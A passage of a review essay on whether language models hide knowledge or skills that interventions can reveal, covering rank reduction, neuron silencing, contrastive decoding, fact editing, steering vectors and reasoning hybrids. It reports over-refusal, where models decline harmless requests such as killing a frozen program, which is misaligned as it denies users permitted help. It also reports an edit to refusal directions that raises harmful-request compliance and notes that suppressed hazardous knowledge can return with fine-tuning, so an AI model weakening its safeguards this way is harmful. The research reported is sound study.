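| a | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 |

"Spain" was already the second choice before the cut. If the cut had only lowered "the" and "a" and kept all other words in the same proportions to one another, "Spain" would have risen to about 0.18. It rose to 0.30, so a little under half of the rise came from lowering the two generic words, and the rest came from changes that favoured "Spain" over other words.

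The example also makes GPT-J's gain look less dramatic. A test that checks one token marks "the north of Spain" as wrong, so the model may have needed only a few more words to state some of the facts that rank reduction seemed to recover. Chen and colleagues note that the intact model answers "Spain" when the prompt ends in "the country of". The model did have the fact, as the explanation requires, but a better prompt would sometimes have worked as well as rank reduction.

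Their theory is that feed-forward layers learn simple word associations, such as "in" followed by "the", while attention learns to use the rest of the sentence. To test this, they trained a two-layer transformer on sequences that contain a trigger token. Half the time, the trigger was followed by a target token that differed from sequence to sequence, and the other half by a noise token that was the same in all of them. The model can predict the noise token just by associating it with the trigger, but to predict the target it has to look back at what followed the trigger earlier in the sequence. The full model predicted noise about half the time, in line with its training data. When they removed the second feed-forward layer, the model gave the target a probability of about 0.98.

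The mathematics explains why the association ends up in the feed-forward layer. In a simplified one-layer model, the first step of training raises the noise token's score above the others by roughly

ηα in the feed-forward part, and ηα/N in the attention part

where η is the learning rate, α the probability of noise and N the size of the vocabulary. A handful of examples is enough for the feed-forward part to pick up the association, whereas attention needs a number of examples on the order of N. By then the feed-forward part already accounts for the noise, and what remains for attention to learn is where to find the target.

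Pythia 1B learned in a similar order. It predicted "the" with high probability after about ten training steps. It took about 2,000 steps to give "Mary" a higher probability than "John" or "the" as the next word in "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to".

This theory is consistent with the evidence that feed-forward layers store facts, because rank reduction removes the weak terms of only one or a few late matrices and leaves the other layers unchanged. Weak terms elsewhere do hold facts. *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025) compares four ways of choosing the ranks when shrinking a whole model. With 90% of the parameters of Llama 3 8B kept, accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 29.0% to 19.6% with the best method and to 3.1% with the worst.

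### Rank reduction in newer models

GPT-J is old and weak, and better-trained models may not have its noisy late layers. The newest models in these experiments date from 2024. Chen and colleagues tested three of them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with one to eight worked examples in the prompt. Each cell shows accuracy in per cent before and after rank reduction.

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
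|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0, 66.1 | 72.2, 74.4 | 78.2, 77.0 | 82.7, 82.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7, 46.1 | 50.0, 50.7 | 57.6, 55.9 | 56.0, 53.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.6, 73.6 | 74.7, 75.6 | 78.5, 77.7 | 79.7, 77.0 |

Rank reduction helped all three models when the prompt contained one or two worked examples and hurt them when it contained four or eight. The gain was large only for Phi-3 with a single example, and adding a second example helped it more than rank reduction did (72.2% against 66.1%). Plausibly, worked examples and rank reduction both make habitual continuations less likely, so once the examples have had this effect, rank reduction only does damage. For anyone using such a model today, rank reduction is more useful as evidence of how transformers fail than as a repair.

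### Dates, Bible verses and a black apple

Silencing a few interpretable neurons shows more clearly what outweighed the right answer. In 2024 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, studied a Llama model that judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.8. Neurons tied to dates and Bible verses were active while it answered, and when the lab silenced them, the model answered correctly. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.8, since 11 September follows 8 September and verse 11 of a chapter follows verse 8. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the lab's founders, presents the error in his 2024 talk *Scalably Understanding AI with AI* as one of several puzzles the lab examined with Monitor, an interface that describes a model's neurons in plain language.

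The removal did not teach the model arithmetic, so the model must already have had some ability to compare decimals. It is harder to tell how much, because the question has only two possible answers, and anything that makes one less likely makes the other more likely. Pairs such as 9.11 and 9.08 would make a stricter test. Here 9.11 is both the larger decimal and the later date, so a model that had only become less likely to answer 9.11 would now get the comparison wrong.

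A reader of the founders' letter reported a similar fix. Llama had answered that "berry" contains no r's. Neurons for currency and Indian cities were active, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When those neurons were suppressed, the model counted two r's. This is one person's anecdote, but as in the first case, the model could do the task and a second meaning of the symbols interfered.

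*Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering* (Lyu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an error by LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. When asked the colour of a black apple in a photograph, the model said red. The researchers had trained a sparse autoencoder on the part of the model that processes images, and for this photograph a latent for red strawberries was more active than the latents for apples. When they suppressed the strawberry latent, the model answered "black".

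The model gave the same answer when they amplified the apple latents and left the strawberry latent alone. As with Sprague's cats, adding something repaired a fault that removing something could also repair, because both changed the balance between the same two signals. Both repairs required the activations to contain the information that the apple was black. If the photograph had been black and white, neither repair could have revealed the apple's colour.

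Lyu and colleagues also describe a case where the model reported a dog in a picture of sheep until they suppressed a dog latent. These are single illustrations, chosen by people who could see the picture and so knew which latent was out of place. Suppressing latents without that knowledge is harmful. On a benchmark that asks whether an object is present, the model scored 84.6%. Zeroing the latents specific to each image lowered this to 63.1%, while zeroing random weaker ones left it at 84.3%. Their automatic method therefore adds more than it subtracts. It compares the latents for a clean image with those for a noisy copy and strengthens those the noise weakened.

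### When a common fact hides a rarer one

The competitor can also be a true fact that answers a different question. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a Qwen model for a very famous African researcher in machine learning. It named Yoshua Bengio, as it might have without the word "African". They also gave GPT-4o a version of the Schrödinger's cat problem in which the cat is already dead when it goes into the box, and asked how likely it was to be alive when the box was opened. GPT-4o correctly answered 0% when the question was short. When the question also listed the other things in the box, it answered 50%, which is the textbook answer for a cat that goes in alive.

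They call this knowledge overshadowing. It happens when two facts share most of their wording and the more common one takes over. To measure it, they trained models from scratch on artificial statements, of which m led from the shared words to a common answer and n to a rarer one. Three quantities matter:

- P = m/n, how much more often the common fact appears.
- L, the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that sets it apart. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" points away from the country's leader, so L is 7.
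- R, the rate at which the rarer prompt gets the common answer, divided by the rate at which the common prompt gets it.

R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of P:

R = a·log(P/P₀)

with a and P₀ constants, so each doubling of P adds the same amount. The same form held for L and for the size of the model. Lines fitted to the artificial data predicted the error rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary language with an average relative error of 8%.

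A wrong answer alone does not show that the model has learned the rarer fact. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, tracked overshadowing during the training of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Early on, the models gave the common answer to nearly 100% of the rarer prompts. With more training this rate fell to zero, and it fell faster in larger models. Huang and colleagues attribute the early peak to training first reducing the error on common facts, which is larger. At that stage the model has probably not learned the rarer fact, so no removal could reveal it. Later, when the model has partly learned the fact, a removal might reveal it.

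They pruned a model of 410 million parameters that had been fine-tuned on invented facts and was still in the recovery phase. They scored each connection between components by its effect on the choice between the common answer and the rarer one, then removed the connections with little effect. On prompts where the intact model had given the common answer, the pruned model gave the rarer one. They show this for selected prompts and report no overall success rate. They also chose how many connections to keep by how strongly the pruned model favoured the rarer answer, so the procedure selected for this result. But the method picks the rarer answer from the words the intact model already ranks highest, so that answer had support before any pruning.

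### Subtracting one prediction from another

Zhang and colleagues' own repair leaves the network alone and subtracts at the output. They run the model twice, once on the full prompt X and once on a prompt X′ that lacks the overshadowed word, and score each candidate by the difference:

score(y) = log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′)

*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) had introduced an earlier version of this contrast. Invented numbers for the question about the African researcher show how it works:

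| Candidate | Probability with "African" | Probability without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.18 |
| A suitable African researcher | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.30 |
| Some other famous researcher | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The suitable name scores highest because the word "African" made it ten times as likely. If the model associated the word with nobody, that name would score 0 like any other, and the contrast would demote Bengio without promoting a better name.

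The contrast can also demote a correct answer. Suppose the popular answer is right and has a probability of 0.90 with or without the word, while a wrong answer rises from 0.01 without the word to 0.02 with it. The right answer scores 0 and the wrong one 0.69. Zhang and colleagues discard candidates with less than 1% of the top candidate's probability, but this wrong answer would pass. Their main protection is to check beforehand whether any word in the prompt is overshadowed.

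DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", does without a second prompt. Chuang and colleagues introduced it in 2023. It takes the prediction the model would make if it stopped at an earlier layer and subtracts it from the final one:

score(y) = log p(y at the last layer) − log p(y at an earlier layer)

If the early prediction for the capital of Australia gives Sydney 0.5 and Canberra 0.1, and the final one gives them 0.5 and 0.35, DoLa scores Sydney 0 and Canberra 1.25. The method assumes that early layers supply whatever sounds plausible and later layers add the facts. Rank reduction seems to assume the opposite, since it deletes something that late layers add. The two are compatible if late layers add both facts and generic words, but then DoLa will amplify some of the generic words too.

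Zhang and colleagues compared both contrasts with ordinary output on Llama 2 7B Chat. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Test | Ordinary output | DoLa | Contrast with masked prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbs with a prescribed ending | 28.8 | 32.5 | 41.9 |
| Passages with a swapped name | 8.5 | 13.8 | 26.8 |
| Overshadowed facts about time | 41.4 | 53.6 | 65.0 |
| Overshadowed artificial statements | 20.8 | 31.8 | 46.8 |

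The results for Mistral 7B were similar. DoLa helped in every row, and the masked prompt helped more, perhaps because it targets the particular word the model neglected.

In the first two tests, the right answer is in the prompt. In one, the model must finish "Actions speak louder than" with "thoughts". In the other, it must answer from a passage edited to give a different name in place of the true one. The gains on these tests show that a memorised answer can outweigh the text in the prompt, not that the model recovered a fact from memory. Whether they count as improvements also depends on what one wants from the model. In their work on H-neurons, Gao and colleagues counted following a misleading passage as a fault, while the second test rewards nearly the same behaviour.

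### Needless refusals

A model that refuses to explain how to kill a frozen program is clearly capable of explaining it. But it is difficult to remove the cause of such refusals while keeping the justified ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that justified and unjustified refusals rise and fall together along a shared direction, so a repair has to separate them first.

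Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, did this with one extra step. They computed a direction w for needless refusals, the usual difference of averages between harmless requests that sound dangerous and plainly harmless ones. This direction overlapped with r, the direction for justified refusals. They therefore took the overlap out of w before using it:

w′ = w − (w·r)r

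with r of length one. Projecting out w′ leaves the component along r untouched. They tested the edit on five chat models. Each cell gives the percentage of requests the model answered, before and after.

| Model | Harmless requests, OR-Bench | Harmless requests, XSTest | Harmful requests, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 60.9, 74.2 | 56.1, 57.6 | 5, 5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.3, 47.6 | 86.4, 93.9 | 4, 6 |
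| Llama 2 7B | 14.8, 65.6 | 13.6, 42.4 | 3, 5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.5, 26.7 | 24.3, 34.8 | 2, 4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.7, 30.5 | 40.9, 51.5 | 5, 5 |

Llama 2 7B went from answering about one in seven of the harmless OR-Bench requests to two in three. It also answered more harmful requests, rising from 3 to 5 out of 100 on one set and from 1.6% to 5.4% on another, so the separation was good but not perfect. The gains were largest on OR-Bench, which also supplied the examples for w. On a third harmless set, no model gained more than 6 points.

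For the harmless requests, Wang and colleagues counted any reply as an answer unless it opened with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Gibberish would pass that test, but the models had not broken down. Scores on general knowledge changed by less than a point, and Llama 2 7B's perplexity rose only from 11.6 to 11.8. Separately, people who judged the edited model's replies to the XSTest requests found that it answered 85.2% of the safe ones and none of the unsafe ones.

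The replies are the best evidence that the model already had the knowledge. Before the edit, Llama 2 7B responded to a question about how to kill the lights in a room by declining to give instructions for "harmful or violent activities". After the edit, it told the user to find the switch, usually near the door, and flip it. The model may represent such requests as harmless even while it refuses them. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that, in one model's activations, needlessly refused requests overlap with requests the model answers, while rightly refused requests form a separate group.

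Many needless refusals remained, including about seven in ten on OR-Bench for the two larger Llama 2 models. The protective step is probably one reason. If a harmless request activates the direction for justified refusals, the edit leaves that activation in place, and the model still refuses. Some of these requests are also harder to classify than the one about the lights. Wang and colleagues give the example of asking how to cut off the head of a fish, where a cautious model's response warns against it because it could harm the fish's health.

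## What does it take to supply knowledge that is missing?

Removing a refusal or a competing answer helped because the models already contained a better answer. Strong models have stored most of Wikipedia, but a recent, private or very rare fact usually has to come from outside the model. Researchers can try to supply it by adding a vector to the activations, editing the weights, training the model further or putting a document in the prompt.

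### One shift for every question

Ordinary steering adds the same vector v whatever the question is, while each fact needs its own answer. Suppose a model has never met two invented countries, Arvenia, whose capital is Tolm, and Bessara, whose capital is Quill. If a researcher adds v after the last layer, then apart from the final rescaling every token gets a fixed bonus b on top of its usual score s. To get both capitals right, the researcher needs

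b(Tolm) − b(Quill) > s(Quill) − s(Tolm) when the question is about Arvenia

b(Tolm) − b(Quill) < s(Quill) − s(Tolm) when it is about Bessara

The left side is the same in both lines, so both can hold only if the unsteered model already leans more towards Tolm when the question is about Arvenia. A model with no information about either country does not lean this way, so no v will work.

The argument is weaker at earlier layers, because the later layers are non-linear and can make the same v have different effects on different questions. A fixed vector can also supply a single fact if researchers add it only where the subject appears. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), one task is to learn that a codename such as "City 12345" stands for London, and adding a vector at the codename's last token can achieve this. In early layers, even the difference between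 the activations for London and for the codename works well as the vector. But each codename needs its own vector, which only links the new name to information the model already has about London.

Testing how much a fixed vector can teach requires a task that the model cannot have met in training. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) generated a small neural network with random weights and had a Qwen model predict the network's four outputs for any four whole numbers between −50 and 50. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on 50,000 examples. They trained a second copy, the student, only on unrelated text generated by the first, because skills sometimes pass between copies this way. They left a third copy's weights unchanged and used correct answers to train a single vector, which they added at one layer at the end of the prompt.

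The vector explained 39% of the variation in the correct outputs and the student 38%. A simple linear formula explained 27%, and the copy fine-tuned on the task explained 92%. When the researchers added 0.5 to every input, the student explained 29% and the vector 11%. When they wrote the original numbers as English words, the student explained 16%, and the vector did worse than always giving the average answer.

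Letter counting gave a similar result. A trained vector raised accuracy from 27.3% to 48.8%. The best student reached 59.8%, and its teacher 95.2%. On counts higher than any in the training data, accuracy was 0% with the vector and 11.1% for the student.

A model can learn something new from a fixed vector. The untouched model could barely produce four numbers in the right format, but with the vector it outperformed the linear formula. It still learned less than half as much as it did from fine-tuning, and most of that smaller gain disappeared when the inputs changed slightly.

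### What each kind of change can express

In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) analyse mathematically which functions steering and fine-tuning can produce. They simplify a layer to x + F(x), where x is the incoming residual stream and F(x) is what the feed-forward part adds. Fine-tuning can change F(x) but not x. The steering they study multiplies the sum, so it changes both together.

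In their example, F(x) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the task is to raise the output for x = 2 from 4 to 10 without changing the output for x = −2. The table also includes a fixed shift for comparison.

| Change | Output for x = 2 | Output for x = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | −2 |
| Add a fixed 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Steer by multiplying the sum by 2.5 | 10 | −5 |
| Fine-tune by multiplying F by 4 | 10 | −2 |

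Fine-tuning succeeds here because F responds to only one of the two inputs. If the target were to double both outputs, steering would succeed and fine-tuning F would fail, because F is zero for −2 and fine-tuning it cannot change that output.

Most of the steering in this work depends on the input, so its main result, an average accuracy within 0.9 points of full fine-tuning, is weak evidence about fixed vectors. Adila and colleagues also trained fixed vectors. In four models, these vectors averaged 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning. That loss is small, but the six tests covered reasoning, maths and comprehension, and none required facts that the models could only have learned from the fine-tuning data.

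### Vectors from an expert

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) claim in *EXPERTSTEER* that fixed vectors can transfer knowledge from a stronger model to a weaker one. To get a medical vector, they ran medical and non-medical texts through a model specialised in medicine and trained a classifier to tell the two apart by their activations. They took the direction that most affected the classifier's output, converted it to the target model's dimensions where necessary, and added a multiple of it at up to ten layers. The table shows average scores on three medical exams.

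| Target model | Unsteered | With the expert's vectors | Fine-tuned | The expert itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0 | 57.0 | 56.4 | 76.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.7 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 76.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 31.2 | 32.2 | 40.6 | 76.6 |

Llama gained as much from the vectors as from fine-tuning. But a direction that separates medical from other text is unlikely to specify which drug treats which disease. It could mark the question as medical, and so help the model choose among the options with knowledge it already had.

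A result from finance supports this interpretation. On one test, Qwen scored 76.2% and the finance expert 64.3%, yet the expert's vectors raised Qwen to 78.4%. The expert may have known a few things that Qwen did not, but a simpler explanation is that the vectors helped Qwen use its own knowledge better. Gemma, which initially scored not far above chance on the medical exams, gained one point from the vectors and nine from fine-tuning, as one would expect if it lacked the knowledge and the vectors didn't supply it.

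Two findings suggest that the expert's vectors do transfer knowledge. Wang and colleagues report larger gains in smaller Llama models, which they attribute to those models having stored less. And on one medical exam, a vector made from Llama itself raised its score from 61% to 63%, while the expert's vector raised it to about 66%. But an expert may just represent the subject more distinctly, which would give a cleaner vector that contains no facts. To settle this, one could teach the expert a few hundred invented facts and check whether its vectors pass them on.

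### Writing one fact into the weights

To store many facts, a model needs shifts that depend on the subject. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a model does this. They added noise to the subject of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which usually stopped the model from answering "Seattle". They then restored the original activations one at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward outputs in the middle layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs.

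They therefore treat the output matrix W of a feed-forward layer as a memory. The neurons' activations at the last token of the subject form a key k, and the layer's output Wk is the value stored under that key. Their method, called ROME, changes one value in three steps:

1. It averages the key over about 50 texts that end in the subject's name.
2. It searches for a new value y that makes the model give the new answer. A second term in the search keeps the model's idea of what kind of thing the subject is.
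3. It changes the matrix so that k retrieves y.

The last step has an exact formula:

W′ = W + (y − Wk)qᵀ / (q·k), with q = C⁻¹k

C records how keys vary in ordinary text, and using it minimises the disturbance to other stored values. The added matrix has rank one, meaning that it can only write multiples of a single vector, y − Wk. For any other key k′, the layer's output changes by

(y − Wk) × (q·k′) / (q·k)

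This shift has full strength when the key matches and is zero when q·k′ is zero, whereas a fixed steering vector can't vary with the input.

In a two-dimensional example, let the first number of the output stand for Seattle and the second for Paris. W starts as the identity matrix, so every key retrieves itself, and C is also the identity. To move the Space Needle to Paris, we set k = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1).

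| Subject | Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Eiffel Tower | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Pike Place Market | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit works and doesn't affect the Eiffel Tower, but it also moves Pike Place Market, another Seattle landmark, because the market's key overlaps with the Space Needle's. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so its keys can overlap much less, but overlap becomes harder to avoid as edits accumulate.

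The formula subtracts the old value Wk and adds y. Subtraction alone would only delete "Seattle". The new answer comes from y, and a person has to specify that answer before the search for y can begin.

### After a thousand edits

In a standard test on GPT-2 XL, ROME changed 99.8% of the facts successfully. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) show in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that such figures depend heavily on how researchers test. They used six editing methods to correct questions that Llama 2 7B had answered wrongly, one edit at a time. On average, the edited model answered only 38.5% of them correctly, compared with about 96% in earlier studies. With ROME, it answered 58.5% correctly.

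The earlier tests fed the model the correct answer token by token, so a wrong token could not affect the next one. They also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer. When edited models had to stop by themselves, some kept repeating the answer, and others followed it with something false. In Llama 3 8B, under otherwise realistic conditions, this difference alone lowered ROME's success rate from 78.3% to 55.6%.

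The drop was larger when edits accumulated. After 1,000 successive edits, the average success rate in three models was about 10%, and ROME's was 0.1% in each. Several methods also left the models able to answer almost none of the unrelated questions they had answered before.

Newer methods do better. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, made thousands of successive edits to Llama 3.1 8B. AlphaEdit, a 2025 method, confines each edit to directions that disturb stored facts as little as possible. The paper's own method, GLIME, retrains on some old edits with each new one and also trains on ordinary examples of good answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after all the edits.

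| Method | Correct tokens fed in | Model writes freely | Question reworded | Several facts combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved ROME | 2.6 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 0.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 91.2 | 60.4 | 51.4 | 7.9 |
| GLIME | 93.7 | 83.0 | 80.0 | 18.4 |

The last column shows how well the model can reason with an edited fact. For example, after editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris, one could ask it which country the Space Needle is in. Some of these failures may occur because such questions are hard for a model of this size, even when it learned the facts in the usual way. But they also suggest that an edit installs an answer without most of what follows from it.

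*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with negated questions. If an edit teaches a model that someone speaks English, the model should not answer "English" when asked which language that person does not speak. The researchers found that edited models relied on shortcuts instead of the meaning of the question. One possible reason is that ROME computes its key from the last token of the subject's name. That token can't attend to later ones, so a "not" that comes after the name can't change the key.

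Part of the problem may come from editing facts one at a time. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers who used fine-tuning for editing trained the model on each fact until it was memorised, then never returned to it. After five batches of edits, success was 96% on the last batch but only 51% on the first. Going through all the facts repeatedly, as in normal training, raised one method's overall success on Llama 3 from 75.3% to 99.7%. By using several facts per update and changing only a small part of the network, the team made 100,000 edits without reducing the model's general ability.

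Other recent papers report similar results. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tests up to 500,000 edits and finds that some newer methods remain stable, while older ones, including AlphaEdit, often collapse to near-zero performance. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) reports that, over a run of 10,000 edits, AlphaEdit preserves general abilities well at first but noticeably less well later.

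### Training on unfamiliar facts

Learning new facts can also damage a model's knowledge of old ones in ways that tests of general ability might miss. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) describes fine-tuning a model on a mix of facts it already knew and facts it did not. The model learned the new facts slowly, and as it learned them, it became more likely to give false answers about things it had known before.

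In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), the model mainly learned the question-and-answer format in its first one or two passes through the data, and its accuracy on known facts that were not in the training data peaked at 93%. Then it began to learn the unfamiliar facts in the data, and accuracy on the known ones fell by about 15 points. Accuracy stayed stable when the researchers left the unfamiliar facts out, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found a similar loss with facts about invented people. The model learned the new individuals slowly, while its performance on the old ones dropped quickly. Mixing old facts into the new training data helped only partly.

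The repair depends on whether the model has lost the old facts or merely can't retrieve them. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven mixtures of questions, from entirely familiar to entirely unfamiliar. They then looked for sparse autoencoder latents whose activation rose or fell steadily as the share of unfamiliar facts grew. They used these latents, one at a time, to steer the models trained only on unfamiliar facts. The table shows accuracy on questions outside the training data.

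| Model | Trained on familiar facts | Trained on unfamiliar facts | The same, with the best single latent steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3% | 17.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.0% | 19.1% | 22.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.9% | 15.7% | 21.9% |

Steering one latent recovered between about a fifth and two-fifths of the lost accuracy. For the main latents, the model trained on familiar facts could also recall 72–87% of the recovered facts, so the damaged model had probably kept them. Steering latents that did not change with the training mixture had little effect or reduced accuracy. The researchers chose the best latents using the same questions as the results in the table, but the gains were nearly as large on a separate test set.

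Suppressing latents usually helped more than amplifying them, which suggests that the new training had added something that interfered with recall. But the benefit did not come simply from removing what the training had added. The best latent for Llama had become less active as unfamiliar facts increased, and suppressing it further still helped. The best settings also pushed latents well past their level in the model trained on familiar facts. Dimakopoulos and colleagues therefore do not claim to have found the mechanism of forgetting. Some of the effect may be specific to geography, because many of the recovered answers were countries and capitals, and two of the latents respond to place names.

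Fine-tuning on new facts can supply missing knowledge but also introduce something that stops the model from recalling facts it had already learned. Steering may recover some of those old facts afterwards, but the model learned the new ones only through training.

### Models that never saw the facts

In most experiments, researchers cannot be sure that a model lacks a fact. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, made sure by controlling the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents that a filter had linked to a hazardous area of biology. The stricter filter removed between 8% and 9% of the documents. On questions about the filtered subject, the models trained on filtered text did no better than chance when they could not compare the answer options. Their general abilities were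 unaffected.

The researchers then trained the filtered models further on text about the missing subject. The gap persisted through up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as when developers had suppressed such knowledge after a model had learned it. Suppression can leave the knowledge in the weights but block its use, so it may return quickly once something disturbs the block, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject almost from the beginning.

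When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models immediately did well on the same kind of question, as did the unfiltered ones. The filtered models had lacked the facts, but they could read and use them once they were supplied.

Retrieval relies on this ability, and it fails if the search finds the wrong document or the model doesn't use the right one. Some models in the filtering study had an additional safeguard that interfered with processing the hazardous subject, and these failed the questions even when the prompt contained the answer. A memorised answer can also interfere, as it did when Zhang and colleagues gave models passages with a swapped name. Subtraction helped there because the name was already in the prompt and the model's memory was preventing its use.

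## Is failed reasoning a missing skill or an unused one?

A model can have every fact a question requires and still answer wrongly, because it also has to combine the facts and catch its own mistakes. Reasoning models, which developers train to think before answering, are much better at this than the base models they start from, which are trained only to predict text. The extra training may teach a model new skills, such as checking a result or giving up on a dead end. Or the base model may already have learned these skills from ordinary text but rarely use them.

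### Skills that need a cue

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this by steering base models to behave more like reasoning models. To find out what kinds of steps a reasoning model takes, they averaged its activations over each sentence it wrote and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. The versions they used had only 5 to 15 latents, so each latent had to cover a broad kind of step, such as checking an intermediate result.

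Next they trained a vector for each kind of step, to produce that step in the base model. They ran the reasoning model's solutions through the base model and looked for places where the two models predicted different next tokens. At each one, they used the reasoning model's most active latent to identify the kind of step. They then adjusted that step's vector so that adding it made the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's token.

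The resulting hybrid writes one token at a time:

1. Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes it.
2. If they disagree, the reasoning model's most active latent selects a kind of step.
3. The software adds that step's vector to the base model's activations, a little over a third of the way through its layers, and the base model writes the token.

Venhoff and colleagues scored each hybrid by how much of the difference between the two models it made up:

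recovery = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning model's accuracy − base accuracy)

On three sets of maths problems, recovery averaged 76% for four models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems itself and training rewards correct answers. It averaged 11% for models trained by distillation, or imitating another model's written solutions. The 11% seems to include one model trained both ways, since the four purely distilled models average about 8%.

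The contrast is partly due to differences in how much accuracy there was to recover. On one test, distillation had raised a Llama model's accuracy from 32% to 94%, while reinforcement learning had raised the smallest Qwen model's only from 27% to 37%. The fairest comparison is between three reasoning models that share the base model Qwen2.5 32B and reach similar accuracy. The table shows their results on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

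| How the reasoning model learned | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Recovery | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 12% |
| Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 23% |
| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% | 23% |

A vector contains no arithmetic and can only strengthen what the base model's later layers already respond to. A push towards checking at the right moment is enough if the base model can check a result but seldom does, but no vector can trigger a kind of step that the other model takes and the base model never learned. The results therefore suggest that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use its existing skills, while distillation also adds new ones. This makes sense because reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts and distillation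 starts from another model's. But as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, low recovery could also mean that their training failed to find good vectors.

They also argue that a few vectors on a few tokens carry too little information to give away the answers, but choosing among 15 vectors at 100 tokens can in principle convey nearly 400 bits, far more than a numerical answer needs. Other results are better evidence that the hybrids did their own reasoning. The distilled pairs received more steering and gained less from it. In tests on two of the models trained with reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap, but picking the kind of step at random cut this to 20–28%. Replacing the trained vectors with random ones of the same length made the hybrids worse than the base models.

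Even where the base model already had the skill, the repair worked by adding the signal it lacked for when to use that skill. The reasoning model supplied this signal by processing the text at every token. As with the trained cats, a successful addition doesn't rule out an inhibitor, which here would be a component that keeps the base model from checking its work. Venhoff and colleagues did not look for one.

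### A few words from a stronger model

Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, intervened on the text instead of the activations. The base model Qwen3 0.6B wrote the solution, and the much larger reasoning model Qwen3 8B followed along. At each token they measured the disagreement between the two:

s = −Σ p(base) × log p(reasoning model)

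The sum runs over the vocabulary, and s is high when the base model assigns high probability to tokens that the reasoning model considers improbable. When s rose above both a fixed threshold and a multiple of its recent average, the larger model generated one token and then returned control.

The table gives averages over six sets of maths problems, with eight attempts at each problem.

| Who writes the solution | Tokens from the 8B model | Correct attempts | Problems solved at least once |
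|---|---|---|---|
| Base 0.6B alone | 0% | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| With help at random tokens | 25% | 26.4% | 55.2% |
| With help at the start only | 25% | 25.7% | 58.4% |
| With help at high disagreement | 4% | 29.1% | 61.4% |
| With help at high disagreement | 13% | 52.4% | 80.0% |
| Reasoning version of the 0.6B model | 0% | 43.4% | 64.1% |
| Reasoning 8B alone | 100% | 78.1% | 87.3% |

Correcting 4% of tokens restored more performance than correcting 25% at random, so it matters which tokens the larger model writes. The size of the recovery depends on the measure and the target. Shen and colleagues report 91%, which counts problems solved at least once and uses the small reasoning model as the target. The recovery is 53% when measured by the share of correct attempts, and 25% if the target is also changed to the 8B model.

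The strongest disagreements mostly came in the first fifth of a solution, often at words that determine how it proceeds, such as "first", "suppose" or "wait". In a word problem about football, the base model misread a clause and repeated itself indefinitely. With help, it stopped at the clause, made a short check and reached an answer of 16 goals.

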